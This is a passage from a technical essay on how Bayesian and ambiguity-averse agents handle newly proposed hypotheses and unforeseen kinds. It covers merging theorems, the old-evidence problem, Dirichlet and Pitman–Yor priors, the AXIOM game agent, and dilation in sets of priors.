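Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, for both repaired agents, the completed agent measure holds a grain of every hypothesis from the time someone formulates it. If one of these hypotheses is true, the completed measure merges strongly with it. The agent's forecasts of the next observation match the completed measure's, so the agent merges weakly with the true hypothesis.

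The proof doesn't cover the agent's forecasts of the more distant future. The agent makes those forecasts with its current hypotheses, whereas the completed measure also reflects hypotheses that will arrive in the meantime. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the agent merges strongly too. The missing proof matters because long-run forecasts converged far more slowly than next-toss forecasts in QuantEcon's simulation.

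The guarantee also assumes a particular scheme, which specifies, for every possible record, which hypotheses people will have proposed and how much weight the agent will have given them. Under any one scheme, the sequences on which the agent fails have total probability zero, but different schemes have different failing sequences. An ordinary Bayesian has the same limitation. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a fixed class of hypotheses containing the truth such that, for every sequence of observations, some prior makes the agent fail to converge on that sequence.

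The theorems apply only after someone has formulated the truth, and they don't give a rate of convergence.

### Openness against convergence

If the shares given to new hypotheses have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero. If they sum to 0.5, for example, at most ten new hypotheses can ever receive 5 per cent or more. A new hypothesis with a share of s can raise the variance between predictions by at most s(1 − s) when it arrives, so the disagreement that arrivals produce must also shrink towards zero.

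The limit applies only when a hypothesis arrives. If the hypothesis then predicts well, it gains weight in the usual way, so a small initial share may only delay the disagreement. Suppose an agent is confident that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and then the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, arrives. If the new hypothesis starts with 5 per cent of the weight, it typically takes about 145 tosses to match the weight of the old one. If it starts with 0.01 per cent, it takes about 450. In both cases, the variance between the two predictions peaks at 0.0025 and then falls as the true hypothesis gains most of the weight.

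Mourtada and Maillard measure the cost of openness in terms of forecasting loss. Their method lets the learner choose any positive number as a newcomer's weight when it enters, and the weights don't need to have a finite sum. With the logarithmic loss used for Solomonoff's method, the learner's excess loss relative to any expert, counted from that expert's arrival, is at most

log₂ (sum of all the weights / that expert's weight) bits.

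As with Solomonoff's method, no expert needs to be right. With equal weights, a thousand experts cost the learner at most ten bits.

The same reasoning gives the figures below for an agent that starts with only the true hypothesis, then receives a thousand false ones and credits each with its own past success. The third column shows the product of the factors 1 − p.

| Share of each newcomer | Sum of the shares | Product of the factors | Maximum excess loss |
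|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 6.5 | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| Always 10% | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 152 bits |

Only the rule in the first row satisfies the conditions of Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorems if new hypotheses keep arriving forever. The rule in the second row treats a new hypothesis the same as every existing one, as equal weights do in Mourtada and Maillard's method. The prediction loss from this rule grows so slowly that a million new hypotheses, one at each step, would add at most 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per step. The agent's forecasts must therefore be close to the truth nearly all the time.

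An agent's beliefs may never converge if new hypotheses keep arriving. Suppose a new hypothesis with a 1/1,024 share of the total weight predicts the exact results of the next ten tosses of a fair coin. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and if it is, its weight rises to about one half. Any new hypothesis with a small share s has a chance of about s of matching the true hypothesis's weight in this way. The expected number of times this happens is therefore roughly the sum of all the shares. If that sum is infinite and the new hypotheses are tested one after another, these events become rarer but never stop. If the sum is finite, they eventually stop.

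An agent that gives each new hypothesis 10 per cent of the total weight increases its log loss by up to 0.15 bits per arrival. These increases add up quickly if hypotheses arrive at every step, but if they arrive only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total is at most about three bits over the first million steps. Mourtada and Maillard mention an earlier method by Györfi and colleagues that adds more complex models at exponentially increasing intervals and resets all the weights to be equal each time. Such an agent can remain open to large disagreements forever with little average increase in loss per step, provided that the disagreements become rare enough.

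Mourtada and Maillard also consider a learner that expects the best expert to change over time. At step t, it redistributes a fraction 1/t of the total weight among all the experts, including discredited ones. If two experts share this fraction equally, each starts the hundredth step with at least 0.5 per cent of the total weight. This preserves some disagreement without any new hypotheses, although the minimum weight shrinks as t grows.

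Later work allows experts to leave as well as arrive. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) describes a procedure for experts that each enter and exit once. The procedure keeps excess loss low over every interval in which an expert is active, and its memory use depends on the largest number of experts active at once. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the experts include human annotators and automated systems whose availability changes over time.

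### The cost of ignoring old evidence

The forward-looking agent gives a new theory no credit for explaining what people already know. In 1859, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, and physicists considered this strong support for the theory. Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule, explaining Mercury's orbit would not have counted as support, and the theory could have gained support only from new observations, such as the measurements of bending starlight in 1919.

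The underlying problem, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980, is that an agent already certain of some evidence cannot change its beliefs by updating on it again, so old evidence seems unable to confirm a new theory. The philosopher John Earman stressed the problem of how a Bayesian can take on a new theory at all. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists both problems as unsolved, and notes that scientists seldom choose all their hypotheses before seeing the data, as a strict Bayesian should.

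Wenmackers and Romeijn designed the hybrid agent so that old evidence could count for hypotheses proposed later. The inspector's five positive tests support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, even though she thought of it only after the tests. The new hypothesis also changes how she describes the evidence, from five infected dishes to five dishes that appear to be infected.

A forward-looking inspector who gave contaminated strips a starting weight of 5 per cent would have to order more dishes. If the strips are contaminated, every further test is positive and multiplies the odds of contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five. The new hypothesis has 57 per cent of the weight after two more tests and 99.4 per cent after five. The variance between the predictions for the next test starts at 0.03, rises to 0.16 after two tests and falls to 0.004 after five. Ignoring the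 old evidence therefore gives the inspector a period of disagreement that the hybrid agent would largely have skipped. The delay matters little when the next test uses one dish, but much more if new evidence is rare or dangerous to collect.

Earman also worried that if each new theory takes its prior from a shrinking catch-all, later theories will start with too little probability to compete. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's prior indefinite. Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that new theories keep receiving too much prior probability, but their own repair has the problem Earman described. If a reserve of 10 per cent halves with each new theory, the tenth starts with about 0.01 per cent, and no amount of old evidence can raise it.

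How serious this is depends on where the new hypothesis came from. If someone built it to match the record, counting the record in its favour uses the same evidence twice. Einstein didn't adjust general relativity to fit Mercury's orbit, so this objection has little force against counting the orbit as evidence for his theory. The forward-looking rule treats both cases alike because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the hypothesis. An agent could distinguish them by hiding part of its record from whoever proposes hypotheses and scoring new hypotheses on that part alone.

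Other responses to Glymour change what counts as the new information. Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the theory gains confirmation when the agent discovers that it implies the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this assumes the agent already has the theory among its propositions. *The Value Provided by a Scientific Explanation* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2022) responds to Glymour by analysing what an explanation adds to a theory beyond prediction.

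Researchers also disagree about how much convergence should matter. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) uses "forward-looking Bayesianism" in a broader sense, for a view that places requirements on the beliefs an agent will come to hold, including that they converge to the truth. It traces the idea to work by the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1963. On this view, the hybrid agent's failure to converge is a serious defect, even if the agent treats old evidence sensibly.

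If each hypothesis's prior is fixed in advance by its complexity, old evidence could count without rewarding overfitting. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* claims that Solomonoff's method avoids the old-evidence problem in this way. A hypothesis that lists the results of 100 tosses of a fair coin typically needs a program of about 100 bits, so its prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This cancels its advantage over the fair-coin hypothesis, which gives the same record a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A short theory that explains a long record keeps its advantage, no matter when someone thinks of it. But no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every hypothesis, so a real agent would have to estimate these priors, and if it set an overfitting hypothesis's prior too high, old evidence would again reward overfitting.

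## Priors that leave room for the unforeseen

The open-minded agents described so far wait for someone to propose a new hypothesis and then decide how much belief to give it. An agent could instead start with a prior under which it expects new kinds of thing to keep turning up. Such a prior specifies how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind, and what the agent will believe about that kind when it first observes it.

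Statisticians call this approach Bayesian nonparametrics. Despite the name, the models do have parameters, but their number isn't fixed. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, Gershman and Blei (2011) introduce the idea through clustering. In an ordinary mixture model, every observation comes from one of several clusters, and the analyst must choose the number in advance. But a psychologist who thinks that several mental processes produce people's response times may not know how many there are. A nonparametric model assumes infinitely many clusters, only a few of which appear in any finite set of data.

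### A restaurant with unlimited tables

The best-known prior of this type is the Dirichlet process. Its rule for grouping observations is called the Chinese restaurant process. Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins, the co-author of the merging theorem, took the name from San Francisco's Chinese restaurants, which seemed to have endless seating. Each customer is an observation, and each table is a kind. The rule has one adjustable number, a, which is greater than zero:

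1. The first customer sits at the first table.
2. The second customer joins the first with probability 1/(1 + a) and otherwise starts a new table.
3. After n customers, the next one joins a table that already has m people with probability m/(a + n), and starts a new table with probability a/(a + n).
4. Each new table receives its properties at random from a "base distribution", which the analyst chooses beforehand.

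With a = 1, three customers all sit together with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The first two share a table and the third sits alone with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The first and third share a table and the second sits alone with the same probability. Gershman and Blei prove that, in general, the probability of a seating plan depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the order of arrival.

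The rule describes customers one at a time, but it defines a single probability function over all possible seating plans. An agent that uses it is therefore an ordinary Bayesian whose prior was complete before the first observation. The properties of every new kind come from a base distribution chosen in advance, so nobody can add a hypothesis built to match the record, as people could with the open-minded agents.

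### How quickly new kinds become rare

Under the Dirichlet process, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind depends only on a and the number of observations, n. With a = 1 and n = 100, it is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

The Pitman–Yor process adds a second number, the discount d, which is at least 0 and below 1. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Areal Linguistics* (2009) gives its seating rule: a table with m people attracts the next customer in proportion to m − d, and a new table does so in proportion to a + dK, where K is the number of tables in use. The chance of a new kind is therefore

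(a + dK) / (a + n).

With a = 1, d = 0.5 and 20 kinds in 100 observations, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is 11/101, or about 11 per cent. Each discovery makes further discoveries more likely. With d = 0, the rule is the Dirichlet process again.

*The Kernel Pitman-Yor Process* (2012) compares how fast the number of kinds grows under two priors. It grows with the logarithm of n under the Dirichlet process and with n raised to the power d under the Pitman–Yor process. The figures below use a = 1 and d = 0.5.

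| Observations | Dirichlet: expected kinds | Dirichlet: chance the next is new | Pitman–Yor: expected kinds | Pitman–Yor: chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 21 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 224 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.0001% | 2,255 | 0.11% |

The best process for an agent depends on its environment. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (2011) lists many quantities that follow power laws, including the number of species in each plant genus and the number of people in each city. The Dirichlet process cannot reproduce these patterns, so an agent that used it in such an environment would soon become too sure that it had seen everything.

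Under both priors, new kinds appear less and less often but never stop appearing. For the Dirichlet process with a = 1, the chances of a new kind after the first, second and third observations are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. These are the same shares that the equal-weight rule gave to arriving hypotheses, and their sum is also infinite. Doubling a long record adds about 0.7 kinds on average, however long the record is.

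### What a new kind does to disagreement

Suppose an agent meets lamp machines of various makes, each stamped with its maker's name. Each make has its own chance of showing green, and the agent's base distribution is uniform over chances from 0 to 1. The agent uses the Dirichlet process with a = 1 to predict which make it will meet next. So far it has seen 54 greens in 60 presses on make A and 10 in 40 presses on make B.

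For each make, the agent's world models are the possible chances of green, weighted by the evidence. The variance between their predictions is 0.0016 for make A and 0.0045 for make B. When the agent then meets a machine of make C, the variance for that machine is 0.083, more than fifty times the figure for make A.

The agent's beliefs about the old makes barely change. The probability that its next machine will be of make A falls from 59.4 to 58.8 per cent, because one more machine has turned out to be of another make. Its forecasts for makes A and B themselves don't change. In an urn example by Schipper, even the probabilities of drawing red or blue stay the same, because the probability given to a newly discovered colour comes entirely from the share reserved for unknown colours.

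The models therefore disagree again only about the new kind, and ordinary learning removes that disagreement. The variance is 0.011 after nine greens in ten presses on make C, and 0.0009 after 90 greens in 100 presses.

The agent also foresaw this disagreement before it met make C. It gave a new make a probability of about 1 per cent and could use the base distribution to calculate how much its models would disagree about one, a forecast that a catch-all often can't provide. The expected variance, averaged over the makes it might meet next, was 0.0035, and almost a quarter of this came from the 1 per cent chance of a new make.

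The base distribution also determines how much disagreement returns. Suppose it had a mean of 0.9 and was as concentrated as if the agent had already watched about a hundred presses. The variance for make C would then be only 0.0009 when the agent first encountered it. An agent that learned its base distribution from experience could end up in this state on its own. After meeting hundreds of makes that all showed green about nine times in ten, it would confidently expect the same of a make it had never tried, because its disagreement about new kinds would have collapsed too.

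### When the kinds are hidden

If no maker's name reveals the kind, the agent must also infer whether an observation belongs to an old kind or a new one. Psychologists who model animal and human learning call such hidden kinds latent causes. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies the idea to fear. An animal learns that a light predicts a shock, and then the experimenter stops giving shocks. In older theories, the animal gradually unlearns the connection, but in latent-cause theory it may infer a second cause, under which lights come without shocks. It learns about the two causes separately, so its original expectation stays intact and can return later.

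On any one trial, the learner may give the new cause a probability of 0.2 and the old one 0.8. If the old cause made a shock certain and the new one ruled it out, the variance between their predictions would be 0.16. This disagreement is about which cause is active, and it can arise even if the learner knows exactly what each cause does.

The usual prior in these theories is the Chinese restaurant process. *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer’s disease*, for example, uses it to model how mice assign each experience to a cause they have already learned or to a new one.

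### Betting on unknown species

The problem of predicting unknown kinds is much older than these models. A naturalist who has caught a hundred butterflies may want to know whether the next will belong to a species she hasn't yet caught. Zabell (1992) describes the general problem as one of outcomes "for which no slot has been provided". The observer has never thought of such an outcome, which is different from having considered it and given it a probability of zero.

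In 1838, the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed what may be the first explicit rule for the probability of seeing something new. After n observations, the next is of a new kind with probability 1/(n + 1), the same as in a Dirichlet process with a = 1. The rule works like an urn that initially holds one black ball. Whoever draws a coloured ball returns it with another of the same colour, and whoever draws the black ball returns it with a ball of a new colour.

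Good (1953), building on an idea of Alan Turing's, used the data, without a prior, to estimate the chance that the next observation is of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. In one of Good's examples, a sample containing 2,048 different words had an expected coverage of 87.3 per cent, so the next word had a nearly 13 per cent chance of being new.

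The methods can give very different estimates from the same data. Suppose an agent has seen 20 kinds in 100 observations. The chance of a new kind is 1 per cent under De Morgan's rule and 11 per cent under the Pitman–Yor process with a = 1 and d = 0.5. The Good–Turing estimate is also 11 per cent if eleven of the kinds appeared only once, but it is zero if every kind appeared at least twice. Part of the gap comes from the choice of a. De Morgan's rule is the Dirichlet process with a = 1, which implies only about five kinds in 100 observations, so seeing 20 is strong evidence against that value. The best-fitting value is about 7, which raises the Dirichlet process's estimate to 7 per cent.

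Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, asks what it means for someone to have beliefs about things she cannot conceive of. She can't bet on a particular unknown object, but she can make bets that refer to objects only by when they appeared, such as a bet that the third draw will match the first, or that it will match nothing drawn before.

Schipper proves that a person's bets follow the Pitman–Yor rule exactly when they satisfy four conditions, given standard assumptions about rational choice:

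- She is indifferent between two patterns of draws if both contain groups of the same sizes.
- She doesn't rule out any pattern.
- Her probability for a known object depends only on how often it has appeared and how many draws there have been.
- Her probability for a new object depends only on how many different objects have appeared and how many draws there have been.

If her probability of drawing a new object doesn't depend on how many different objects she has seen, her bets follow the Dirichlet process. An observer can then work out a and d from her choices. For instance, after 100 draws, a ticket that pays £101 if the next object is new would be worth £1 to someone who follows De Morgan's rule and cares only about average winnings. When a new object appears, both processes leave the odds between known objects unchanged, as Reverse Bayesianism requires.

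### New kinds without new concepts

The beliefs Schipper describes survive every discovery because they concern only whether something new will appear, not what it will be like. The base distribution in a Dirichlet or Pitman–Yor process also describes what a new kind may be like, but only in terms of properties the agent can already represent.

The lamp-machine agent's prior covers any number of new makes, as long as each has some chance of showing green, but it doesn't include a make that responds to the user's voice. Similarly, a chemist in 1760 could have expected to discover new gases and had a rough idea of how heavy or flammable they might be, but a prior over those properties would not have included the theory that burning consumes oxygen.

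These priors don't represent ontological change in the full sense, because every possible new kind was in the hypothesis class from the start. The arrival of a new kind is a surprise, but the old vocabulary can describe it. An agent with no basis for choosing one base distribution could keep many, as in the statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model.

### Wrong about the number of kinds, right about the next observation

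An agent with one of these priors may never find out how many kinds there are. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives an example in which all the data come from one bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves, all with the correct variance, so a single cluster would describe the data perfectly. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster goes to zero.

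This happens because there are many ways to add a superfluous cluster. With a = 1, the prior probability that all n observations share a table is 1/n. The probability that one particular observation sits alone while the others share a table is only 1/(n(n − 1)). But any of the n observations could sit alone, so the total probability of these arrangements is 1/(n − 1), slightly more than 1/n.

Moving one observation to its own cluster lowers the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 1.4, so the data do little to rule such arrangements out. Miller and Harrison show that these arrangements alone keep the posterior probability of one cluster below about 74 per cent in the long run. Arrangements that split off two, three or more observations add further terms, whose total grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on.

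The agent's forecasts still converge to the truth, because the extra clusters either contain a share of the data that shrinks to zero or nearly duplicate the real cluster. The agent remains uncertain about how many kinds there are, but its models' predictions come to agree. An agent that treated each extra cluster as a discovery would keep finding new kinds in data from a single source.

Miller and Harrison extended the result in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) to Pitman–Yor mixtures and to most of the common types of cluster. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reviews possible remedies. One is to put a prior directly on the number of clusters, which under fairly general conditions makes the posterior converge to the correct number. But this prior assumes that the number is finite, so an agent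 that adopts it expects to stop finding new kinds eventually. Another remedy is to learn the parameter *a* from the data. This works in some cases, but researchers don't know whether it works for the multidimensional bell curves that analysts most often use for clustering.

People seem to make a similar mistake. In *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity*, Teng, Wenliang and Zhang (2026) showed 21 participants a series of "lava stones" from invisible volcanoes, then asked them how many volcanoes there were, where they were and how widely each scattered its stones. When all the stones came from one bell curve, participants reported three volcanoes on average. They reported more volcanoes after 70 stones than after 10, although their estimate of where stones would land had become more accurate.

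Teng and colleagues found that a variant of the Chinese restaurant process fitted the answers best. In this variant, new clusters become less likely as the number of clusters grows, which the researchers attribute to limited memory. In a later experiment with 216 participants, people preferred a false description with several clusters to the true one with a single cluster, though both fitted the stones about equally well.

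### An agent that adds new types of object as it plays

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent of the same name that builds its world model in this way. The agent sees only pixels on the screen. It groups them into objects, sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, and learns how objects move and what happens when they meet. Each of these four tasks has its own mixture model, which can add components.

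For every new observation, the agent scores how well each existing component predicts it. It then takes the score of an empty component, which predicts from the prior alone, multiplies it by a constant that plays the role of a, and compares the result with the best existing score. For object types, this constant is 0.0001, so the agent creates a new type only if the best existing one predicts the object less than a ten-thousandth as well as an empty one would. Every 500 frames, it also tries to merge similar components in the part of the model that covers interactions.

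The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games, with 10,000 steps of play and ten runs per game. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied for the highest in two and had the lowest in two. In Hunt, where the player collects useful items and avoids obstacles, it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. In Cross, where the player has to cross a busy road, it scored −68, against −48 for BBF and −27 for DreamerV3.

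The result in Cross shows how an agent's categories affect its estimate of what it still has to learn. AXIOM seeks out situations it expects to be informative. When it merged all its safe moves up the road into one component, that component soon had plenty of data, so AXIOM expected to learn little more from those moves. It expected to learn more from collisions with the various cars, so it kept colliding with them. Without merging, each position on the road kept its own component, AXIOM still expected to learn from the unexplored positions, and the score rose to −34.

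The researchers also changed the colour or shape of every object halfway through each game. After a shape change, AXIOM usually recognised the objects as types it already knew. After a colour change, it often created new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Its rewards dropped and then recovered, as one would expect if its uncertainty had temporarily returned. However, the test measured only rewards, so it did not show whether disagreement returned.

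In Explode, the player catches bombs that a moving bomber drops. After the colour change, AXIOM created new types for the player and the bombs, but it classified the recoloured bomber as the old player. AXIOM assigns each observation to a single component, so it kept no rival hypothesis about what the bomber was. A full Bayesian learner would have divided its belief between the possibilities, and the disagreement between them could have revealed the mistake. The researchers could correct the error by making AXIOM ignore colour when identifying objects. This didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

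## Whether new awareness widens or narrows a set of priors

Most of the agents described so far assign one probability to each event, even if they average many models to get it. An agent can instead keep a set of probability functions without averaging them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity".

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. A single prior can't explain this preference, because it must give at least one colour in the unknown urn a probability of one half or more. But suppose people hold a set of priors, in which the chance of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and judge each bet by its worst case. Then a bet on either colour in the unknown urn has a worst case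 of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the known urn.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this reasoning into a rule called maxmin expected utility. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in its set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent does the same with its top models.

The natural measure of disagreement for such an agent is the gap between the lowest and highest probability in its set, which is 0.4 for red in the unknown urn. The priors carry no weights, so an outlying prior counts as much as any other. Some economists have shown that new awareness can widen this gap, and others have shown that new awareness narrows it. These results are compatible, and Ani Guerdjikova has co-written papers with both.

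### Starting from a single prior

Suppose a doctor's records show that a new drug cures 60 per cent of patients. She then learns of a blood marker that half of all patients carry. She does not know that the drug cures 80 per cent of carriers and 40 per cent of everyone else.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, study an agent that has one prior and then discovers new states. They work out when its new preferences follow the maxmin rule and meet two conditions. Unambiguity Consistency keeps the original states unambiguous but allows new ones to be ambiguous. Likelihood Consistency preserves the relative likelihoods of the original states, as Reverse Bayesianism does.

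The doctor's original states are "cured" and "not cured". If these stay unambiguous, every prior in her new set gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The priors can still differ about how the cures divide between carriers and other patients. As with the procedure and its unrecorded attribute, the overall rate only limits the rate for carriers, here to between 20 and 100 per cent. The gap for carriers, whom she couldn't previously ask about, is therefore 0.8 in the widest set that fits these constraints.

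This gives the doctor a reason to prefer familiar bets. The true chance that a random patient is a cured carrier is 0.4, the same as the chance that the patient is not cured. But her priors put the chance of a cured carrier anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, so its worst case is 0.1, and she would rather bet on "not cured". Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over newly discovered ones.

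The two conditions have different effects when a discovery adds a state outside the old list. Suppose a filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely, and then thinks of dramas. If her priors only have to keep the old odds even, the probability of a drama could range from 0 to 0.4, and the probability of a thriller would then range from 0.3 to 0.5. The probabilities of the old states become ambiguous too, but the odds between them stay even. If all her priors must also assign the same probability to each old state, say 0.4, a drama gets exactly 0.2. Ambiguity could then arise only if she discovered several new genres at once and didn't know how to divide the 0.2 among them.

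Dominiak and Guerdjikova (2021), in *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries*, consider only discoveries that split old states. Their agent estimates how each old state divides and has some degree of confidence in that estimate. Suppose the doctor is 70 per cent confident in her estimate that two thirds of cured patients are carriers, which puts cured carriers at 0.4 of all patients. One way to combine her estimate with her confidence is to let the remaining 30 per cent of the "cured" probability be split in any proportion between carriers and non-carriers. The probability of a cured carrier then lies between 0.28 and 0.46. A complete pessimist values a bet on cured carriers at 0.28, as the maxmin rule does, and a complete optimist values it at 0.46. How much a discovery widens the set therefore depends on the agent's confidence, while the resulting caution depends on both its confidence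 and its pessimism.

### Ambiguity from factors nobody has named

Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, treat limited awareness as the source of ambiguity. In their main example, an official must choose between a cheap hygiene campaign and an expensive quarantine to respond to an epidemic. The campaign's success rates in trials differ too much between countries to be due to chance, so the official can tell that some factor is missing, but not what it is.

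She could average the trials, but the average would be wrong for any particular country. She could guess how closely her country resembles each of the others, but she couldn't justify her guesses to anyone who guessed differently. The remaining option is to keep the whole range.

The missing factor is household size. The campaign succeeds with probability 0.64 if households are small and 0.35 if they are large, so the official's priors run from 0.35 to 0.64. Success is worth 1 with the campaign but 0.5 with the quarantine because of its cost. The quarantine has a 0.8 chance of working, so its expected utility is 0.4. The campaign's worst-case expected utility is 0.35, so the official chooses the quarantine.

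Then she becomes aware of household size and gives small households a probability of 11/24. The campaign's chance of success becomes a single number, 0.48, so she switches to it. The new concept has removed the ambiguity and made her less cautious. Grant and colleagues describe her earlier choice as an instance of the precautionary principle.

In the general model, a fully aware agent would have one prior over all the relevant propositions. An agent that is unaware of some of them instead has a set containing one prior for each way those propositions could turn out, plus all the averages of these priors. Three such yes-or-no propositions can produce eight priors before averaging. Each time the agent becomes aware of one of the propositions, its list of states doubles and the number of these priors halves, until one remains. On questions the agent could already consider, each new prior is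 a weighted average of two old ones, so the gap between the priors' answers cannot grow.

The result depends on the agent having a definite probability for the newly discovered factor. If the official could say only that small households had a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, the campaign's chance of success would lie between 0.38 and 0.58, and she would still choose quarantine. If she had no idea what the probability was, the full original range would return.

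The model also assumes what Grant and colleagues call coherence. This means that before the agent can name a factor, its set of priors already matches the beliefs it would have if it knew how the factor turned out. They note that an observer could in principle test this by eliciting the agent's fully aware prior and calculating what each earlier set should have been. Coherence is plausible for household size, since the trials had already revealed its effects. It is much less plausible for a chemist in 1760, whose range of beliefs about burning would have had to match what knowledge of oxygen would imply.

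### The same doctor in both models

The doctor's marker gives opposite results in the two models. In the version that follows Grant and colleagues, she initially thinks the cure rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, and when she learns of the marker, she also learns its effects.

| Model | Any patient, before the discovery | Untested patient, afterwards | Known carrier, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
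| Dominiak and Tserenjigmid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Grant and colleagues | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose an older drug cures half of all patients, with or without the marker. The doctor in the first row initially chooses the new drug. After the discovery, she still gives it to untested patients but gives known carriers the older drug, even though they are the patients the new drug would help most. The doctor in the second row initially chooses the older drug because the new drug's worst-case cure rate is 0.4. After the discovery, she gives the new drug to both untested patients and known carriers.

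The models differ because the set in the second row already reflected the marker's effects before anyone named it, while the single prior in the first row did not. A single prior cannot become narrower, so if ambiguity changes at all, it must increase. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also extend their model to agents that already have several priors, with a rule they call reverse full-Bayesianism. If a doctor with the wider starting set preserved the old ratios within each of her priors, her range for an untested patient would stay at 0.4 to 0.8. The range can narrow only if she can also average the priors, which requires a probability for the marker.

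The records determine which starting point is realistic. If every hospital treats a mixture of carriers and non-carriers, each one cures about 60 in 100, and nothing suggests a missing factor. If carriers live in some regions and non-carriers in others, some hospitals cure about 80 in 100 and others about 40. If the true rate were 60 per cent everywhere, chance would seldom move a hospital more than ten patients from 60, so the doctor could infer that an unnamed factor was affecting the results. An agent whose models have come to agree because the records are uniform is like the doctor in the first row.

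Grant and colleagues' theorem covers only discoveries that divide old states into finer ones. They set aside the surprises that arise when an agent has tacitly assumed that a real possibility is false. Piermont treats such discoveries the same way as refinements, much as de Canson does, by supposing that the old list already included an event for everything "not yet understood". A set of priors can then narrow as the agent discovers more, but only if it contained a suitable range for that event from the start.

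### Widening without a new concept

Testing a patient for the marker makes the first doctor's problem worse. Before the test, all her priors give the patient a 0.6 chance of a cure with the new drug. If the test is positive, the chance lies between 0.2 and 1. If it is negative, the range is the same, because the cure rates of the two groups must average 0.6. Either result makes her abandon the new drug, so by the maxmin rule she would do better not to test.

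This effect is called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. They point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

Dilation can happen without any change of concepts. If the doctor had known about the marker since medical school, but nobody had ever recorded it alongside the drug's results, the test would widen her range by the same amount. Nielsen and Stewart's coin toss, which split two opinions that had agreed about a "match", also widens the range of an agent that keeps both opinions as a set. A discovery is therefore clearly the cause only if the range widens before any new observation.

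The doctor's range widens in both directions because the marker is a good sign under some of her priors and a bad sign under others. If she knew that carriers do at least as well as other patients, a positive test would give a range of 0.6 to 1 and a negative test 0.2 to 0.6. The test would then be useful, because she would give carriers the new drug and everyone else the old one.

Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two possible remedies: changing the rule for updating a set, and excluding sets that dilate. Neither is attractive here. An updating rule that discarded priors for predicting the test result badly would discard none, since they all assigned a positive result a probability of one half. Excluding the set would require the doctor to claim, without evidence, to know which way the marker works.

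*Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models dilation also appears in the limit, as data accumulate. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, report that earlier authors contrasted dilation with the long-run merging of opinions. A set of priors can also stay wide because evidence cannot change the individual priors. If each of the doctor's priors assigns probability 1 to one particular cure rate for carriers, no number of tested patients will change any of them, so the range cannot narrow.

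### Naming a colour nobody has drawn

In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley proposes a set of priors that allows learning from data. His standard problem is predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents. Someone who doesn't know which colours are possible can't list the outcomes in advance, so Walley requires that the answer not depend on the list used.

His imprecise Dirichlet model starts from an ordinary type of prior, which combines a guess t at a colour's share with a strength s. The strength says how many draws the guess is worth. After a colour has come up m times in n draws, its probability on the next draw is (m + st)/(n + s). Walley keeps s fixed but admits every possible guess from 0 to 1, which gives the range

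m/(n + s) to (m + s)/(n + s).

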